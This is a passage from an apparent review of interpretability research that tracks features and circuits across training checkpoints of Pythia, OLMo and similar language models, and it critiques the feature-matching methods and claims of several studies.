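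However, the penalty is the same if the crosscoder splits the feature into two entries, one present only early and the other only late. On the word "seven", the single entry has strength 1 and length 1 at both checkpoints, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. The two entries also give $2\lambda$, but in that version one number feature disappears and another appears. Only a shortage of entries discourages the crosscoder from splitting the feature.

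*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* makes a similar argument for why splitting should be uncommon, and describes it as rare in practice. But for one concept, long passages of repeated text, the number of successive entries rose from three to eight as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 entries. The number of times entries for that concept appeared and disappeared therefore depended on the size of the dictionary.

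A good match can also hide a difference in what two features do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared features from autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of an image model. The relative difference between what two features add to the layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their strengths across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $r = 1$ and both similarities are 0.9, the difference is 0.38, which exceeds Li's limit of 0.25. Li also ablated each feature and its match separately and compared the changes in the model's output. The changes were similar enough for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When Li kept every direction but changed which inputs activated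 it, the matched directions were identical and no pair passed.

The formula doesn't work well across checkpoints, because a feature that has rotated by 90 degrees has $c = 0$ and fails even if later layers have rotated with it. Comparing how ablation changes a language model's predictions would avoid this problem, since the vocabulary stays the same throughout training.

Every matching method also needs a baseline for how many features appear to change when the network hasn't. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries that differed only in their training seeds. With 512 entries, 91.8% of features had a match in the other dictionary, but with 32,768 entries, only 54.5% did. If a researcher trained 32,768-entry dictionaries at two checkpoints, nearly half the features might seem to disappear between them even if the network had not been trained in between. How researchers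 pair the features matters much less. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

### Simple and complex features

*Evolution of Concepts* applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random initial weights. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly, and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

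A language model rated the complexity of 100 of these later features, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites many contexts. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. The timing of a feature's peak is a poor guide to its complexity, since it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

The order was clearer for some well-known types. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the structure of the induction circuit. Yet Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000, so researchers would date induction differently depending on whether they track heads or features.

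The features' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, so matching by direction would have recorded most of the features as new at that point, while the crosscoder counted them as continuing. For features that barely existed before step 1,000, the earlier direction may mean very little.

The researchers checked whether the length of an entry's direction is a fair measure of its presence. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations when the entry was active. The classifier's error fell as the length grew, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence that the length reflects how easily the entry can be read from the activations. But the classifiers' labels came from the crosscoder, so the check can't show that the crosscoder's entries are the right units.

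They also looked at which features the smaller model used to predict the verb in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Three different features contributed most to the right answer at different points in training. Ablating a few dozen features disrupted the task throughout training, so these features had some causal role.

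A feature can be present without mattering to a task, and its importance can change at different times from its presence. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much each feature affected subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint. In Pythia, one feature responded to "man" as a word or part of a word. Of its total effect over three checkpoints, 52% came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A researcher who had only the first two checkpoints would have concluded that the model had stopped using it.

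### The proposed "scaffold"

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim for feature histories in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They studied Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, they trained separate TopK autoencoders on four layers. They then matched features one to one between neighbouring checkpoints, accepting a match if the features' activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

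Stecher and colleagues called a feature a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the smaller model's carriers and 59% of the larger model's were already present. The carriers' firing patterns already resembled their final ones, but their directions were still almost unrelated to their final directions. They conclude that training first selects what the carriers respond to, then adjusts their directions for the rest of the run.

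Some of this follows from the definitions. A feature that lasts for four of the six checkpoints has to appear by the third, at step 40,000. The researchers also cite the presence of every carrier by step 1,000 as a sign of early commitment, but they had required carriers to be present at all six checkpoints, so no other result was possible. The matching rule also favours features with stable firing patterns and places no condition on their directions. Matching by direction might have produced a group with stable directions and more variable firing. A crosscoder can't show whether firing patterns or directions change first either, because its entries have the same strengths at every checkpoint by design.

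The researchers call the carriers and the links between them a scaffold. They also linked broader features to narrower ones that fired mostly on the same tokens. At step 1,000, 31% of the active features in the smaller model and 23% in the larger one were carriers or could be reached from one through such links. By the end of training, those shares had risen to 64% and 53%. Stecher and colleagues argue that a single snapshot can't reveal this structure, because it shows only a flat list of features with no record of which came first.

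We can't identify the carriers from one snapshot, but only because the definition of a carrier refers to the past. The links come from firing patterns at one checkpoint, so someone with only the finished model could build a similar hierarchy from its broadest features. Knowing the ages of those features would help explain the finished model if older broad features did something that newer ones don't. The researchers tested this by ablating groups of features across all four layers. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, with 95% intervals.

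| Features ablated | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent broad features | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the carriers and the less persistent broad features overlap. In the larger model the difference is clear, and it is the study's best evidence that a feature's age matters. However, the researchers matched the two groups by layer and tier in the hierarchy, but not by how often the features fired. The carriers may simply have fired on more tokens, a difference one could observe in the finished model. The paper also describes the ablation inconsistently, once as setting the features to zero and once as replacing them with their average. These methods can have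 quite different effects on features that fire often.

Nearly all the damage in the smaller model came from removing 19 carriers that the researchers found hard to interpret. These responded mostly to encoding errors, character fragments and web page separators. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 together raised it by 0.001. The interpretable carriers therefore had no measurable joint effect on the model's predictions, although the word "scaffold" suggests that they support the rest.

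In another test, the researchers kept the final model but gave each carrier the direction it had at step 1,000. This did about as much damage as removing the carriers, which confirms that the later directions matter. The test doesn't show that the carriers are special, because later layers had also changed since step 1,000, so an outdated direction might disrupt any important feature.

The researchers could partly predict at step 1,000 which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their predictor ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time. But in the smaller model, only 4 of its top 37 choices became carriers. That is nine times the rate expected by chance, but the predictor is still far too inaccurate to identify the scaffold early.

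They repeated the analysis with several other random initializations and with a larger training budget for the autoencoders. The number of carriers changed by at most 12%, and the gap between the top two rows of the table reappeared every time in the larger model. They report no test of how well two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint match each other. That control matters because, in the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Song and colleagues had found that autoencoders trained on the same, unchanged Pythia model agree much better on frequent features than on rare ones. Some of the narrow features may therefore have disappeared from the autoencoders but remained in the model.

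### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Circuits made of attention heads avoid part of this problem. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, a model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary".

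They first worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model does this. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others use that information to steer attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely. To test whether an earlier checkpoint used the same steps, the researchers blocked each connection in turn and compared the damage with that from blocking everything that could affect that step.

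Individual heads changed roles. One head in the smallest model that learned the task became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In a task about dates, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role late in training, just as a head in the last layer gained it. The steps for solving the name task were much more stable. The connections the researchers tested generally accounted for more than half of the possible effect, and the final step for more than 70%, from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

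This result supports describing a model by its algorithm rather than listing its heads, and it resembles what Ji and colleagues later saw in their bracket-matching circuit. It gives less support to premise 5, because Tigges and colleagues found the algorithm in the finished model and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. Their measures could have shown that the algorithm was absent at those checkpoints, but not that some other algorithm was also contributing.

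Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found similar turnover in the induction heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right earlier token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. About two-thirds of the final induction heads had passed this test within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But of all the heads that passed either when the circuit first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. In OLMo 1B this was because heads joined later, while in the other two models some of the strongest early heads also dropped out.

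Ablation showed that some of the heads that had lost the induction pattern were still important. In Pythia, removing the early heads lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but made almost no difference at the end of training. By then, these heads attended mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it was. One head in OLMoE also lost the induction pattern completely, but removing it from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, when accuracy on the test was only about 4% to 5%. It now found earlier occurrences of the current token, which is a step in the same circuit. A researcher who followed only the attention pattern would have concluded that all of these heads had left the circuit.

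### Directions of the training path

One could also look for parts in the path the weights took, without choosing features or heads in advance. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, tried this with small transformers that learned three tasks at once: $x + y$, $xy$ and $x^2 + y^2$, all modulo 97. The tasks had separate output layers but shared the rest of the network. Xu treated the weights at each checkpoint as one long list, subtracted the initial weights and used principal component analysis to find the main directions of the path.

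None of these directions belonged to a single task, as some might have if the path had divided into parts. Removing any one of the first three ruined all three tasks. Yet the tasks were separable in the finished network. For each task, Xu found the directions in which small changes to the weights affected that task's loss most. Removing ten such directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by about one point at most. Xu describes this as a separation in the network's activations, although the experiment removed directions from the weights.

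The result is evidence against identifying a network's parts directly from its training path, at least with this method. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how far the weights moved along them, and one large movement can help several tasks. The network that copied two numbers was a more favourable case, because it learned to copy each number at a different time and by a separate route.

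Xu nevertheless sees the path as key to understanding the finished network, because three to five of its directions were usually enough to rebuild the shared layers with more than 95% of their original accuracy. Simplifying each weight matrix separately to 64 components gave accuracies between 3% and 87%. But the comparison is uneven, because each path direction contains as many numbers as the network has weights. A single direction, from the initial weights straight to the final ones, would rebuild the network exactly, and finding it requires no checkpoints in between.

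### The circularity objection

Researchers track features with the same autoencoders and crosscoders whose results are in dispute. If two decompositions of the finished network are both plausible, the features in each may develop in an orderly way over training. In that case, tracking them can't show which decomposition is right.

For example, suppose the network with three colours and three shapes learns to represent colour by step 1,000 and shape by step 2,000. A dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes would contain three features that form at step 1,000 and persist, and three more that form at step 2,000. A dictionary with an entry for each combination would also have a "blue" feature at step 1,000, but at step 2,000 it would have "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" instead. This looks like a general feature dividing into specific ones, which is also a natural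 way for a network to develop.

Matching by firing wouldn't expose the mistake. If all nine combinations are equally common, "blue" is active on a third of inputs and "blue square" on a ninth. The correlation between them is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{9} - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}}} = 0.5$$

which just meets Stecher and colleagues' threshold. One-to-one matching would pair "blue" with one of the three combinations and count the other two as new features that fire on a subset of its inputs. In their terms, "blue" would have begun to recruit descendants.

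Changes in the network can also make a method fail partway through training. In the last layer of the smaller Pythia model, Stecher and colleagues found that the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while overall loss kept falling. Training the autoencoder ten times as long hardly changed the final number. The researchers explain that the layer's activations had become concentrated in about 13 dimensions, which an autoencoder with 32 active features couldn't describe well. The layer did change, but it is misleading to describe that change as hundreds of features dying.

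A defender can reply that researchers should match features by one property and check the matches by another. If two features fire on the same inputs and ablating either has the same effect on the model's predictions, the match is less likely to be an accident of the method. Researchers have only partly done this. Bayazit and colleagues measured causal effects as well as the lengths of directions, and Stecher and colleagues compared directions after matching by firing. But none of these checkpoint studies required matched features to have similar ablation effects, as Li's study of different seeds did.

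A more demanding test is to use a training history to predict the result of an ablation that nobody has run yet. The result could then count against a rival history that predicted something different. Stecher and colleagues predicted which features would persist, but not what removing each one would do. Xu's ablations of induction heads come closer to this test. A head that had dropped out of the circuit should no longer have mattered, which was true in Pythia but false for some heads in OLMoE. A successful prediction would be good evidence for a decomposition, but the deciding experiment would still be an ablation of the finished network.

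Repeating the analysis with other random seeds is easier, and Stecher and colleagues did so. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three seeds and found that all of them reconstructed activations well, which doesn't show that they learned the same features. Xu had only one training run of each billion-parameter model. Repetition can rule out accidents of a single run but not a consistent mistake, such as an autoencoder's tendency to learn combinations.

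### Which models have checkpoints

Few large models come with the checkpoints that this work needs. Pythia provides 154 per model, starting with the random initial weights, for models of up to 12 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues used only Pythia, partly because some of OLMo's checkpoints were missing at the time. OLMo 1B's earliest public checkpoint comes after 2 billion training tokens, and OLMoE's comes after 20 billion. OLMoE already had induction heads by then, so researchers outside the project cannot use its public checkpoints to study how those heads formed.

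Wide gaps between checkpoints also make it hard to tell sudden changes from gradual ones. In Xu's study, the share of OLMo's heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint examined. The change could have been abrupt or spread over most of that interval.

Researchers can't always use every available checkpoint. A crosscoder needs memory and computation in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so *Evolution of Concepts* used only 32. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their search for circuits because of the computation required. None of these studies analysed features or circuits in a model with more than about 7 billion parameters.
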